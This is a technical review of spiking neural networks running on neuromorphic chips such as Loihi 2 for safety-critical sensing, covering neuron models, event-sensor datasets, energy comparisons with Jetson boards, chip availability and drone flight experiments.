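# Spiking neural networks on neuromorphic chips for safety-critical sensing: capabilities, security and reliability

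## What are spiking networks, event sensors and neuromorphic chips?

In a spiking neural network (SNN), units exchange brief all-or-nothing pulses, or spikes, over time. A conventional network, the kind behind most image and speech recognition, passes continuous numbers between its units, and nearly every unit computes on every input. A spiking unit computes mainly when a pulse reaches it. Neuromorphic chips are processors that exploit this difference. They place memory beside many small computing cores, so that the network's connection strengths (its weights) do not have to be moved across the machine for every calculation. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth are the best-known examples. *Spike-based neuromorphic computing* (Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and colleagues, 2025) credits the word "neuromorphic" to Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology who built analog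 circuits in the 1980s that behaved like neurons and synapses.

Such chips work well with event sensors, which report only changes in a signal. The combination could provide fast perception on very little power, so engineers have proposed it for drones, vehicles, spacecraft and medical devices. Many of these uses are safety-critical, meaning that a wrong output or a missing one can injure someone. Examples are a pedestrian detector in a car and an implant that should raise an alarm before a seizure. Gesture control for a television is not safety-critical, even if it runs the same network on the same chip. The definition includes missing outputs because an event sensor facing a motionless scene normally sends almost nothing, and a broken one may also send nothing.

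### The spiking neuron

Most engineering work uses the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps one running number, the membrane potential V, which rises as spikes arrive and drains away between them. In software, time advances in steps, and at each step t the neuron computes

V(t) = β · V(t − 1) + w · x(t)

Here x(t) is 1 if a spike arrived at that step and 0 otherwise, w is the weight of the connection, and β is the leak factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old potential remains. If V(t) reaches the threshold θ, the neuron emits a spike and V returns to zero. *Activation-Energy Pruning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) gives the rule in this form.

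This example compares two inputs that differ by a single spike, using a leak factor of 0.9, a weight of 0.4 and a threshold of 1.

| Step | Potential with spikes at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Potential with spikes at steps 1 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.76 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.4 = 1.084: fires, resets to 0 | 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.4 = 0.724: stays silent |

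If one of the three spikes is lost, the neuron produces no output. Spike timing can also prevent firing. If all three spikes arrive, but at steps 1, 3 and 5, the potential peaks at about 0.986 and the neuron never fires.

This neuron model has many variants. In the widely used tutorial *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021) prefer a "soft" reset, which subtracts the threshold from the potential instead of clearing it. In the example above, this would leave a potential of 0.084 after the spike. They also note that several low-power commercial chips drop the leak (β = 1) to save a multiplication. A neuron without a leak gives an event from ten seconds ago the same weight as one from a second ago, so the three spread-out spikes above would make it fire. Results for one kind of neuron therefore do not necessarily hold for another.

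### Event sensors

Each pixel in an event camera, also called a dynamic vision sensor (DVS), works independently, with no frame rate. The pixel stores the logarithm of the brightness at its last event and sends a new event when the current log brightness differs from the stored value by a set amount, the contrast threshold C. A rise produces an ON event and a fall produces an OFF event. The pixel then updates its stored value.

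Suppose the threshold C is 0.2 and the brightness at a pixel rises from 100 to 150 units. The natural logarithm of the brightness rises by ln(150/100), or about 0.405, which is just over twice the threshold. The pixel therefore sends two ON events, one as the brightness passes roughly 122 and another at roughly 149. A rise from 10 to 15 would also produce two events because only the ratio matters, so the sensor works in both dim and bright scenes. *Event-Based Vision in Space* (2026), a survey, puts the time resolution of current sensors at typically one microsecond and their dynamic range above 120 to 140 decibels. An ordinary camera has a dynamic range of about 60 decibels. By the convention for image sensors, 60 decibels is a brightness ratio of a thousand to one and 120 decibels is a million to one.

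Real pixels differ from this description. *Event-based Vision* (Gallego, Delbrück and colleagues, 2019) reports that thresholds on typical sensors can be set between a 10 and 50 per cent change in illumination. At lower thresholds, electrical noise and small differences between pixels trigger many false events. Pixels also respond more slowly in dim light. One early sensor described in the paper followed flicker up to about 3 kilohertz in bright light but only up to about 300 hertz at a thousandth of that brightness.

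A silicon cochlea is an event sensor for sound. It splits sound into frequency channels, much as the inner ear does, and each channel emits events when its signal changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Networks for Event-Based Vision* (Büchel, Lenz and colleagues, 2021) also lists event-based radar and touch sensors.

Event sensors send their output in a format called address-event representation. Each event travels over a shared digital line as a short message with the pixel's position, the time and the sign of the change, for example "column 17, row 42, 1,250 microseconds, ON". Neuromorphic chips move spikes between their cores in a similar way, with an address that identifies the neuron. A still room produces few events, and fast motion produces many. Gallego and colleagues point out that the shared line can saturate, and then events go out at the wrong times. When the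 scene is busiest, this distorts the signal to neurons that depend on timing, like the leaky one above.

Many software studies cut the event stream into short time bins to fit an ordinary computer's arrays, which adds a further distortion. Büchel and colleagues, for example, used 5-millisecond bins for one dataset and kept at most one event of each sign per pixel in each bin. A chip that receives events as they occur therefore gets slightly different input from the simulated network.

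### Spike codes and synaptic operations

All spikes look alike, so the information has to lie in their number or timing. In a rate code, a stronger signal produces more spikes, and the network's answer is the output neuron that fires most often. In a timing code, a stronger signal produces an earlier spike, and the answer may be the output neuron that fires first. Eshraghian and colleagues explain that rate codes tolerate errors because one missing spike among many changes little, whereas timing codes use fewer spikes, and so less energy, and can deliver an answer sooner, but depend more on each spike. Event cameras use a third scheme, delta modulation, which produces spikes only when the signal changes.

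A spiking network's workload is usually measured in synaptic operations, or SynOps. One SynOp is the work done when one spike crosses one connection, so a neuron with 128 outgoing connections that fires three times accounts for 384 SynOps. The total for an input is the sum over all neurons. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, convert such totals to energy by multiplying them by a published figure for the chip's energy per SynOp. The result is an estimate, not a power measurement from a working chip. The SynOp count varies with the input. A spiking network may do far less work on a blank wall than on a crowded street, while a conventional network performs nearly the same number of multiplications on both.

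### Two ways to train a spiking network

Standard training adjusts each weight a little in whichever direction reduces the network's error. To find that direction, the training software computes slopes, which measure how much the output would change if a weight changed slightly. This method fails with spikes because the slope is zero at every potential except the threshold, where it is infinite, so the software cannot use it to find a direction. In the second column of the worked example, the potential stopped at 0.724, and a tiny increase in the weight would still have produced no spike, so the slope there is zero.

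One way around the problem is conversion, which means training a conventional network by the usual methods, then copying its weights into a spiking network that uses firing rates to represent the original numbers. For example, a neuron with no leak, a threshold of 1 and a soft reset that receives 0.3 at every step will fire about 30 times in 100 steps, which represents 0.3 well. In four steps it fires once, giving a value of 0.25. Greater accuracy therefore requires more time steps and more spikes.

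Conversion has improved since Eshraghian and colleagues judged a converted network very unlikely to match its original. *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes a technique that trains the conventional network before conversion to work with the coarse values that a few time steps allow. It says this technique gave the first competitive results at only four steps. The survey calls conversion the most accessible way to put large pretrained models on neuromorphic hardware.

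The other route trains the spiking network directly, with a surrogate gradient. The network runs forward with true spikes. When the software works backwards to compute slopes, it replaces the step at the threshold with a smooth curve. With one common choice, an S-shaped curve centred on the threshold, the slope at potential V is

e^(θ − V) / (1 + e^(θ − V))²

For the silent neuron at 0.724, this gives about 0.245, close to the maximum of 0.25 at the threshold. The software can now work out which way to change the weight. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) is the standard introduction to the method. An attacker who knows the network can use the same slopes, taken with respect to the input instead of the weights.

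Directly trained networks need few time steps in use, but training them takes a lot of memory. The software must store the state of every neuron at every step, so memory grows in proportion to the number of steps, according to *Enhanced Self-Distillation Framework for Efficient Spiking Neural Network Training* (2025). For the same network, a recording of 1,450 steps needs nearly five times as much memory as one of 300.

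Researchers disagree about whether conversion or direct training produces more accurate spiking networks. *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks* (2026) holds that converted networks can match the originals, while directly trained ones generally fall short of conventional networks. Gebregiorgis and colleagues write that direct training with surrogate gradients brings spiking networks close to conventional accuracy or beyond it, and that conversion typically wastes the timing and sparse firing that make spikes attractive. The disagreement probably comes partly from the choice of task. Conversion has done best on still images, where timing carries no information, while safety-critical sensing mostly involves moving objects.

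### The event datasets used in security studies

Some research on the security of spiking networks uses no event sensor and instead converts the brightness of each pixel in ordinary still images into spikes. Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe an earlier attack of this kind, tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections. Such results are little evidence of how a network fed by an event camera or a silicon cochlea would behave. For event data, researchers have repeatedly used three other collections. Büchel and colleagues call two of them, N-MNIST and IBM DVS Gesture, the most common benchmarks in the neuromorphic field. The table gives the size of all three as Raptis and Stratigopoulos used them in 2026, and the accuracy of their networks before any attack.

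| Dataset | Content | Training samples | Test samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 10 handwritten digits | 60,000 | 10,000 | 98.2% |
| Spiking Heidelberg Digits | 20 spoken digits (ten each in English and German) | 8,156 | 2,264 | 76.15% |
| IBM DVS Gesture | 11 hand and arm gestures | 1,176 | 264 | 86.7% |

N-MNIST is an event-camera version of MNIST, a classic set of small handwritten-digit images. Orchard, Jayawant and colleagues (2015), in *Converting Static Image Datasets to Spiking Neuromorphic Datasets Using Saccades*, displayed each digit on a monitor and placed an event sensor 23 centimetres away, inside a cupboard that kept out changing light. Because a still image triggers no events, two motors turned the sensor through the same three small movements for every digit. The recordings therefore contain real noise but no variety in motion. The sensor also only rotates,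 and the picture is flat, so near and far objects never shift against each other as they do when seen from a moving car or drone. Orchard and colleagues intended N-MNIST as a small dataset for trying out ideas.

Event timing barely matters in N-MNIST. Iyer, Chua and Li (2018), in *Is Neuromorphic MNIST neuromorphic?*, summed the events at each pixel, discarded their timing and gave the resulting still images to a conventional network. The network scored 99.23 per cent, better than any earlier method they found, including spiking networks. An experiment on N-MNIST can show how a network handles sparse binary input, but it is weak evidence about anything that depends on when events arrive.

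The Spiking Heidelberg Digits dataset is stronger on that point. In *The Heidelberg spiking datasets for the systematic evaluation of spiking neural networks*, Cramer, Stradmann and colleagues (2019) recorded 10,420 spoken digits from 12 speakers and found that networks needed spike timing to reach good accuracy. They kept two speakers out of the training data to test networks on unfamiliar voices. However, they recorded in a sound-shielded room and used a software model of the inner ear, not a physical cochlea chip, to turn the sound into spikes on 700 channels.

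IBM DVS Gesture is a dataset of people gesturing in front of a real event camera. Amir, Taba and colleagues (2017) collected it from 29 people under three lighting conditions for *A Low Power, Fully Event-Based Gesture Recognition System*. Some gestures differ only in direction, such as clockwise and counterclockwise arm circles, so a network needs timing information to tell them apart. Research groups divide the continuous recordings differently. Raptis and Stratigopoulos used samples of 1.45 seconds and Büchel and colleagues used slices of 0.2 seconds, which makes their accuracies hard to compare. Büchel and colleagues also noticed that their network relied mostly on where in the picture the movement took place, and that it no longer recognised a right-hand wave after a substantial shift or rotation.

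All three datasets are far from the conditions in which a sensing error could hurt someone. They contain no traffic, rain or oncoming headlights, no airframe vibration, and no patient heartbeats or brain signals. Every sample belongs to one of 10, 11 or 20 known classes, whereas a car has to detect a pedestrian among everything else on the street and recognise when there is none. More suitable recordings exist. Eshraghian and colleagues list DSEC, a driving dataset from a pair of event cameras, but neither Büchel and colleagues nor Raptis and Stratigopoulos tested their attacks on it.

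The datasets are also small, especially the gesture dataset, which has only 264 test samples. Each sample changes the measured accuracy by almost 0.4 percentage points. Even a network that classified all 264 correctly could have a true error rate as high as about 1.1 per cent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, a detector making ten decisions a second would make an error roughly every nine seconds.

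## What do Loihi, TrueNorth and later chips offer for running a trained network?

Most digital neuromorphic chips follow the pattern set by IBM's TrueNorth (2014) and Intel's Loihi (2018), which spread a trained network over many small cores that send one another spikes. Most recent measurements come from Loihi 2, which Intel introduced in 2021. Loihi 2 uses far less energy than an embedded graphics processor (GPU) on small networks that handle one sparse input at a time, but the two used nearly the same amount on a larger network for spotting drones.

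### One inference on TrueNorth and Loihi

Before a network runs, software assigns each neuron to a core and loads the weights of its incoming connections into that core's memory. Suppose an event camera then reports a rise in brightness at column 17, row 42. An interface circuit turns the event into a spike message and sends it to the core whose neurons cover that part of the image.

On TrueNorth, a spike arrives on one of the core's 256 input lines. Each line crosses 256 neurons, and an on/off switch at each crossing determines whether the spike reaches that neuron. Each neuron stores four whole-number weights instead of one weight per connection, and a label on the input line selects which to add to the neuron's potential. When the neuron fires, its spike can go to only one input line, so reaching several cores requires extra copies of the neuron. The chip's 4,096 cores contain about a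 million neurons and 268 million crossings, and they advance together in steps of one millisecond. TrueNorth cannot change its own weights, so all training happens elsewhere.

In *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi*, Davies, Wild and colleagues (2021) say that TrueNorth ran useful networks on as little as 70 milliwatts. They also say that few, if any, of its published results beat the best conventional hardware of the time, probably because it was slow and had restrictive features. On one optimisation problem, TrueNorth drew about as much power as Loihi but took a million to ten million times as long. Davies and colleagues work for Intel, a competitor of TrueNorth's maker, IBM, so their assessment may be biased, but IBM itself later dropped spikes from its next design.

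Loihi has fewer neurons, 131,072 in 128 cores, but supports more varied networks. A spike travels between cores as a 32-bit message. The receiving core looks up which of its neurons the spike should reach, reads a weight for each connection and adds it to the neuron's potential, optionally after a delay of up to 63 time steps. Weights have one to nine bits, so software usually has to round the more precise weights that training produces. Each core has only 128 kilobytes for the connections of its 1,024 neurons. That is 128 bytes per neuron, enough for at most 128 incoming connections with one-byte weights. Image networks that use the same weights at every position can share the stored weights, so they need less memory.

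At the end of a step, each core sends out its neurons' spikes, and the cores exchange "barrier" messages. None begins the next step until all have finished, so the busiest core determines how long the step takes for the whole chip. Oh and Lee (2026) explain in *SpikeBill*, a simulator of such chips, that spikes move forward one layer per step. An input that lasts 300 steps therefore needs 305 steps to pass through a five-layer network. With a live sensor, a step commonly lasts one millisecond, so the complete answer arrives five milliseconds after the input ends.

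Loihi can also learn while it runs. A short program changes a connection's weight according to recent spikes in the neurons at either end. Davies and colleagues describe a robot-arm controller that adjusts when the arm picks up a heavy object, and a gesture network that learns new gestures in its last layer. In a safety-critical device, this learning has the drawback that the network is no longer the one its developers tested once the weights change.

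### Loihi 2 and Hala Point

Intel introduced its second-generation research chip, Loihi 2, along with an open-source programming framework called Lava. The first Loihi offered variations on the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Loihi 2 lets researchers write the neuron's behaviour as a small program, with arithmetic, logic and branches.

Spikes on Loihi 2 can also carry a number. These graded spikes make it much easier to convert a conventional network, because a value no longer has to build up as a firing rate over many steps. *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (Brehove, Tumpa and colleagues, 2025) uses them to send only changes in a neuron's output. If the output goes from 40 to 43, the neuron sends a spike with the value 3. With a threshold of 4 it would send nothing, which saves work but introduces a small error. With the threshold at zero, the network's output exactly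 matches that of the conventional network after rounding to 8-bit numbers. Such a network is event-driven like an SNN but doesn't use all-or-nothing pulses, so security results for binary spikes may not apply to it.

Loihi 2 holds about one million neurons and 120 million connections, according to *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke, 2026). Kasenbacher and colleagues count 128 cores, while Brehove and colleagues count 120. An image network can use up a chip's neurons before its room for weights. Brehove and colleagues' drone-detection network has only 3.4 million weights but 2 million neurons, and it takes up five chips. A higher-resolution image needs more neurons, more chips and therefore more power.

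Hala Point is Intel's largest Loihi 2 system. According to Intel, it holds 1,152 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven, supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections, and draws at most 2,600 watts. It is a data-centre machine for research on large networks, whereas a drone or an implant would use one chip or a few.

### What a SynOp estimate leaves out

Intel's published figure for the first Loihi is 23.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per synaptic operation. Suppose a paper estimates that one inference costs 9 millijoules on that chip. The estimate corresponds to

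(9 × 10⁻³ J) ÷ (23.6 × 10⁻¹² J) ≈ 380 million SynOps

This covers only the delivery of spikes to neurons. The chip also has to update the neurons, and a full Loihi running for 300 steps makes about 39 million neuron updates even if few spikes arrive. Sending spikes between cores also uses energy, and sending them between chips uses more.

Idle power, which the chip draws even when nothing happens, is often the largest omission. Oh and Lee report that it made up 58 to 88 per cent of the total in published Loihi 2 measurements. If the same share applied to the 9-millijoule example, the total would be between about 21 and 75 millijoules, before adding neuron updates. A large idle share also limits attacks that try to drain a battery by provoking extra spikes. Doubling the active energy would raise the total by only 12 to 42 per cent, unless the attack also made each inference take longer.

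Energy totals usually also exclude input, output and the host computer. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) measured these on SpiNNaker 2, a chip whose many small general-purpose processors run neuron models as software. It found advantages in energy and latency for the inference itself, but setting up the chip, loading the network and reading out the results took 10 to 100 times as much energy as the equivalent steps on an ordinary processor or GPU. A sensor that runs for months loads its network only once, so the penalty would be smaller in use. The choice of what to count can still decide a comparison. Oh and Lee mention two published reports of a single Loihi measurement that differ sevenfold, because only one includes the small conventional processors on the chip.

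Many papers estimate energy by counting additions, at 0.9 picojoules each, instead of using a neuromorphic chip's energy per SynOp. That figure covers only the arithmetic, on an older 45-nanometre manufacturing process. Oh and Lee reviewed 17 papers on spiking transformers and language models from 2023 to 2026. Thirteen used this method or a close variant, and none reported a measurement on neuromorphic hardware. When Oh and Lee simulated three published spiking transformers on Loihi 2, the energy was at least 10 to 26 times the original estimates, mostly because the chip reads a weight from memory for every SynOp. But after they tuned their simulator to one measured Loihi 2 workload, its prediction for another was 11 to 22 times too low.

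The energy per SynOp is also hard to compare between chips. *Mega* (2026) reports 0.375 picojoules, excluding idle power, on a research chip for image networks. This is about a sixtieth of Loihi's figure. In the paper's comparison with other chips, at least one figure includes operations that the hardware skipped because the input was zero, which makes the energy per operation look lower. SynOps are still useful for comparing two versions of a network on the same chip, but predicting battery life requires measuring the energy use of the whole device.

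### Measured comparisons with embedded GPUs

Researchers usually compare these chips with Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers with a GPU that are common in robots and drones. Meszaros, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2*, ran the same spiking network on Loihi 2 and Jetson hardware to classify the Spiking Heidelberg Digits. Brehove and colleagues compared their converted networks on Loihi 2 with the conventional originals on Jetson boards. They tested them on finding drones in video and predicting a car's steering angle from a dashboard camera. Drone detection accuracy is measured as mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

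| Task | Hardware | Accuracy | Latency | Energy per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (Meszaros and colleagues) | Loihi 2, one chip | 90.9% | 1.54 ms | 0.36 mJ |
| | Jetson Orin Nano | 88.8% | 27.9 ms | 93.3 mJ |
| Drone detection (Brehove and colleagues) | Loihi 2, five chips | 0.62 | 3.20 ms | 11.73 mJ |
| | Jetson Xavier | 0.74 | 3.11 ms | 14.10 mJ |
| Steering angle (Brehove and colleagues) | Loihi 2, one chip | squared error 0.028 | 2.50 ms | 1.31 mJ |
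| | Jetson, from Intel's earlier tests | not given | 5.77 ms | 21.94 mJ |

For spoken digits, Loihi 2 was 18 times faster than the Jetson and used about 260 times less energy. Several features of the test favored Loihi 2. The Jetson ran a spiking network, which suits GPUs badly, rather than a conventional network designed for the same job. It spent most of its time launching three small GPU programs at every time step, and it used 32-bit weights where Loihi 2 used 8-bit ones. The Loihi 2 test replayed one recording from the chip's own memory, so it included no outside input. Intel helped fund the work and employs one of its authors.

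With a live microphone, Loihi 2's energy advantage over the Jetson would shrink further, because the chip must stay on while the person speaks and a spoken digit can last around a second. The figures from Meszaros and colleagues imply idle power of about 0.1 watts for Loihi 2 and 2.3 watts for the Jetson, so staying on for a full second would use roughly 0.1 joules and 2.3 joules. The advantage would fall from about 260-fold to about 24-fold, and almost all of what remains would come from lower idle power, not from sparse spikes.

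*Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) supports an estimate of that size with measurements of a network removing noise from speech in real time. Loihi 2 used 1.1 millijoules per time step and the Jetson Orin Nano used 36.5, about 32 times as much. When the Jetson processed ten steps together, its energy use fell to 3.7 millijoules, just over three times that of Loihi 2. The Jetson again used 32-bit numbers, and a better-optimised version might have narrowed the gap. The network was a conventional recurrent one with many of its weights removed, so Loihi 2 can save energy on sparse networks that do not use all-or-nothing spikes.

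In the drone test, Loihi 2 performed about one-eighteenth as many operations as the Jetson but used only 17 per cent less energy, because idle power on five chips offset most of the saving. Loihi 2 was slightly slower for a single frame and handled 176 frames a second, against the Jetson's 322. The Jetson's energy figure covers its whole main chip, including the ordinary processor, while Loihi 2's leaves out the separate computer that turned video frames into spikes. Counting that computer's energy could put the Jetson ahead. The accuracy gap arose because the Loihi 2 version had to round its numbers to 8 bits, while the Jetson ran at higher precision.

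For the steering network, which fits on one chip, Loihi 2 used about a seventeenth of the energy. The two networks differ by a factor of ten in weights and more than a hundred in neurons, so the results suggest that the energy advantage shrinks quickly once a network spreads over several chips.

Energy use also depends on how sparse the input is. In the drone recordings, only about 2 per cent of the input changed from one frame to the next. At a US Navy exercise where the camera moved more, the share rose to 13 per cent and the energy to 20 millijoules a frame. A camera on a flying drone or a moving car would normally record more change than one on a tripod.

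Kasenbacher and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz tested a different task, in which a network reconstructs an image from a few stored patterns. When they raised the threshold a neuron must pass, fewer neurons stayed active, and Loihi 2 generally finished sooner and used less energy. These savings were often proportionally larger than the loss of image quality, though in some set-ups they were modest. The energy figures leave out idle power, so they are a poor guide to total consumption.

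### When a conventional network does as well

Davies and colleagues concluded in 2021 that ordinary feedforward networks gained little or nothing from Loihi. One SynOp on Loihi uses more energy than a multiplication and addition on a typical accelerator built for conventional networks, because Loihi looks up individual connections while the accelerator streams large blocks of numbers. A converted network that uses firing rates also needs many SynOps to replace one multiplication. On small tasks, Loihi was about as fast as conventional chips, including Intel's Movidius stick, a small accelerator for processing inputs one at a time. Larger networks slowed down because links between Loihi chips carry about one-thirtieth as much data as links within a chip.

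Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, worked out when a spiking network uses less energy than a conventional network that can represent the same values. For example, a neuron that runs for five steps can fire zero to five times, so a 3-bit number can represent its six possible values. The conventional network fetches each weight at most once, while the spiking network fetches it every time a spike arrives. That averages T × s fetches, where T is the number of steps and s is the chance of a spike at each step.

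In their model of typical neuromorphic hardware, the five-step spiking network saves energy only if s is below 5.7 per cent. That is about 0.29 spikes per connection over the whole inference (0.057 × 5), so most neurons have to stay silent for most inputs. *STEP* (2025), which also calculated energy use rather than measuring it, similarly found that a spiking transformer used slightly less energy for arithmetic than a low-precision conventional one, but more once memory access was included.

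This argument is weaker for signals that unfold over time. Yan and colleagues assume in their calculation that the spiking network needs several steps to do what the conventional one does in a single pass, which is true for a still image. For speech or a heartbeat, a conventional network also has to process each new moment as it arrives, and it repeats most of its work when nothing has changed. A network that uses spike timing can also convey more with each spike than the rate code in the calculation. The speech measurements fit this reasoning, since they showed some of the largest advantages for Loihi 2.

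Batching explains much of the remaining disagreement between published ratios. A GPU works efficiently when it handles many inputs together. In the spoken-digit test, a batch of 128 cut the Jetson's energy use for the network without delays to 6.5 millijoules per recording, but raised latency to 156 milliseconds. Loihi 2 used 0.33 millijoules per recording. A data centre can easily collect 128 recordings, but a hearing aid has one microphone, and a car cannot wait for 128 camera frames before braking. Single-input results are therefore the relevant ones for most safety-critical sensing.

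Conventional designs can also skip work when values are zero, which is the main advantage of neuromorphic chips. *SpikeStream* (2025) simulated a group of small general-purpose processors with added instructions for sparse data. On one layer of an image network, its most efficient version used about 3.5 times less energy than the best of four neuromorphic chips, including Loihi, but was almost five times slower than the fastest. Measuring Loihi 2 against real low-power accelerators would be a harder and more useful test than another comparison with a Jetson, which draws watts when idle.

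### Availability in December 2026

TrueNorth is now of historical interest. IBM's later chip, NorthPole (2023), also keeps memory beside the computing cores, but it runs conventional networks with low-precision numbers and uses no spikes. Its results are therefore evidence for placing memory close to computation, but are not evidence for or against spiking networks.

Research groups can borrow Loihi 2 or use it remotely, but it is not an ordinary commercial product. Intel says membership of its neuromorphic research community is free and open to all qualified groups. Meszaros and colleagues used programming software available only to members, and Brehove and colleagues got their board from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. A company that wanted to build Loihi 2 into a medical device would need a supply agreement that Intel does not publicly offer.

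There is no known announcement from Intel of a successor to Loihi 2. A syndicated article by TokenRing (2026) describes the January 2026 release of a "Loihi 3" with 8 million neurons per chip. Kasenbacher and colleagues in June and Oh and Lee in November still worked with Loihi 2. Specifications attributed to Loihi 3 should not go into a design or a safety argument.

Intel has kept neuromorphic computing in its long-term plans. *Intel targets silicon photonics, in-memory computing beyond GPUs* (Liang, 2026) reported in November that the company's chief technology officer, Pushkar Ranade, had included it in the technology roadmap. In early December, *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reported that the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture modelled on the human brain. Tan said it might be neuromorphic and took the brain's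 power use of about 20 watts as his benchmark. He did not announce a chip or a release date.

Buyers who need parts now have to look to smaller companies:

- **SpiNNaker 2** grew out of research at Dresden and Manchester. The Dresden company SpiNNcloud announced commercial systems in 2024. Because its processors run neuron models as software, it is flexible, but it is aimed more at large simulations than at tiny sensors.
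- **Speck**, from SynSense, puts an event camera and a spiking processor on one chip, which avoids much of the cost of moving events between separate devices.
- **Akida**, from BrainChip, is a processor design that other companies can license and build into their own chips. BrainChip's *Sequora IP* advertises a newer design for sensor processing and generative AI on the same hardware.
- **Pulsar**, from the Dutch company Innatera, is a microcontroller with spiking circuits for always-on sensors. Innatera launched it in 2025, and its chief executive, Sumeet Kumar, discussed such chips in Electronic Design's *Is Neuromorphic Computing the Way for AI?* (2026).

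The makers of these products advertise very low power, but they often choose the task and measuring method behind their figures. Most of the independent evidence in this section concerns Loihi 2, which a product developer cannot simply order. Anyone choosing a chip that is on sale would have to repeat the measurements on it, with the intended sensor attached and idle power included.

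## Where have these systems been tried in sensing that affects safety?

Small research drones come closest to relying on a neuromorphic chip for safety. In several sets of flights since 2020, a spiking network on Loihi has helped control a drone, and a wrong output could have caused a crash. Conventional hardware did part of the work each time. The systems tried in cars, satellites and medicine, described below, mostly detected or classified something, and nothing acted on the result.

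### Drones

In 2020, engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands used Loihi to land a small quadrotor. Dupeyroux, Hagenaars and colleagues (2020), in *Neuromorphic control for optic-flow-based landings of MAVs using the Loihi processor*, copied a strategy from honeybees, which keep their view of the ground expanding at a constant rate as they land. This rate, called the divergence D, equals the descent speed V divided by the height h:

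D = V / h

The target D was 1 per second, which means descending at 4 metres per second at a height of 4 metres and at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre. The drone slows down as it nears the ground. A camera can estimate D from how fast points in the image move apart, so the drone does not need to measure its speed or height.

The network had only 35 neurons. Each of the 20 input neurons stood for a range of errors between the measured and the target divergence, and fired when the current error fell within that range. Ten hidden neurons passed spikes on to five output neurons, which stood for thrust changes between −0.4 and +0.4 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity). The thrust command was an average of these values, weighted by how much each neuron had fired recently. The group found the connection weights by simulated evolution. Software started with 100 random networks, scored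 them on simulated landings, kept the best, made slightly altered copies and repeated this for 200 generations.

Loihi then landed the real drone 20 times from a height of 4 metres. Every landing was smooth and took roughly six to eight seconds. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the gesture dataset, 20 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 15 per cent.

Given the same inputs, the network's output neurons on Loihi and in the software simulation agreed 99.7 per cent of the time. Since these neurons were silent about 90 per cent of the time, the disagreements amount to roughly 3 per cent of the spikes. In the real landings the drone seemed to brake later than in simulation, and Dupeyroux and colleagues thought a hardware delay might be the cause.

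Loihi controlled only the vertical motion. An ordinary camera and conventional software measured the divergence, and a motion-capture system, which tracks the drone from outside, held its horizontal position.

Three years later the same laboratory moved the vision task onto Loihi as well. In *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight*, Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues (2023) flew a one-kilogram drone with an event camera pointed at the floor. An ordinary onboard computer cropped the camera's output to the four corners of the image. Every 5 milliseconds, up to 90 events from each corner went to that corner's own spiking network on Loihi. The four networks were identical and had 28,800 neurons in total. Each network estimated how the floor was moving across its corner. Only this vision step ran on the neuromorphic chip, despite the word "fully" in the title,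 and the onboard computer turned the four estimates into thrust and tilt commands for the autopilot.

The drone hovered, landed and flew sideways without outside position data, making about 200 control decisions a second. A motion-capture system was used to position the drone between test runs and as a failsafe during them.

The design assumed a flat, motionless floor, and the training recordings came from the same room as the tests. The error of the network on Loihi was 50 per cent larger than that of the best conventional network in the comparison. A hand-tuned conventional controller reached the target speeds faster than the trained controller, which never reached the highest horizontal speed.

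The group tested landings with the hand-tuned controller under different lighting. Flickering lights produced many more events, but the drone still landed. In near-darkness the camera sent almost no events, the speed estimates went wrong and the landing failed. A steady hover in good light also produces few events, so the event count alone would not have revealed the problem.

Processing speed also depended on motion. In bench tests, Loihi completed 1,637 inferences a second when the recorded motion was slow but only 274 when it was fast. The slower rate was not far above the 200 a second that the drone's controller used. These tests also ran on data already in memory, without the delays of live input.

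The paper's figure of 27 microjoules per inference for Loihi counts only the increase above idle power. On that basis, a Jetson Nano in its faster mode used about 2,800 times as much energy as Loihi. Counting total power instead gives about 3.5 millijoules per inference for Loihi and 120 for the Jetson, a ratio of about 35. As in the spoken-digit test, the Jetson was running a spiking network.

Paredes-Vallés and colleagues could not connect the camera directly to Loihi, so every event passed through the ordinary computer first. *Event-driven Vision and Control for UAVs on a Neuromorphic Chip* (2021) connected the same camera model directly and did all the visual processing on the chip. However, the craft in that study had two rotors, was mounted on a bench, and could only rotate to line up with a pattern on a disk.

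Jiang, Zhou and Fang (2026), in *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation*, tested a drone on a harder task, reaching a target behind a group of obstacles. It succeeded in seven of ten indoor flights and nine of ten outdoor flights. With so few flights, the indoor result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the lens's narrow field of view and to noisy depth measurements in the training data.

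In this system, a Jetson on the drone ran the perception networks, which were spiking networks simulated on a GPU, to estimate distances from the events. The Jetson sent its results wirelessly to a separate computer, where Loihi selected the next point to fly to and sent it back. A conventional camera tracked the drone's position. Navigation therefore depended on a radio link as well as the chip.

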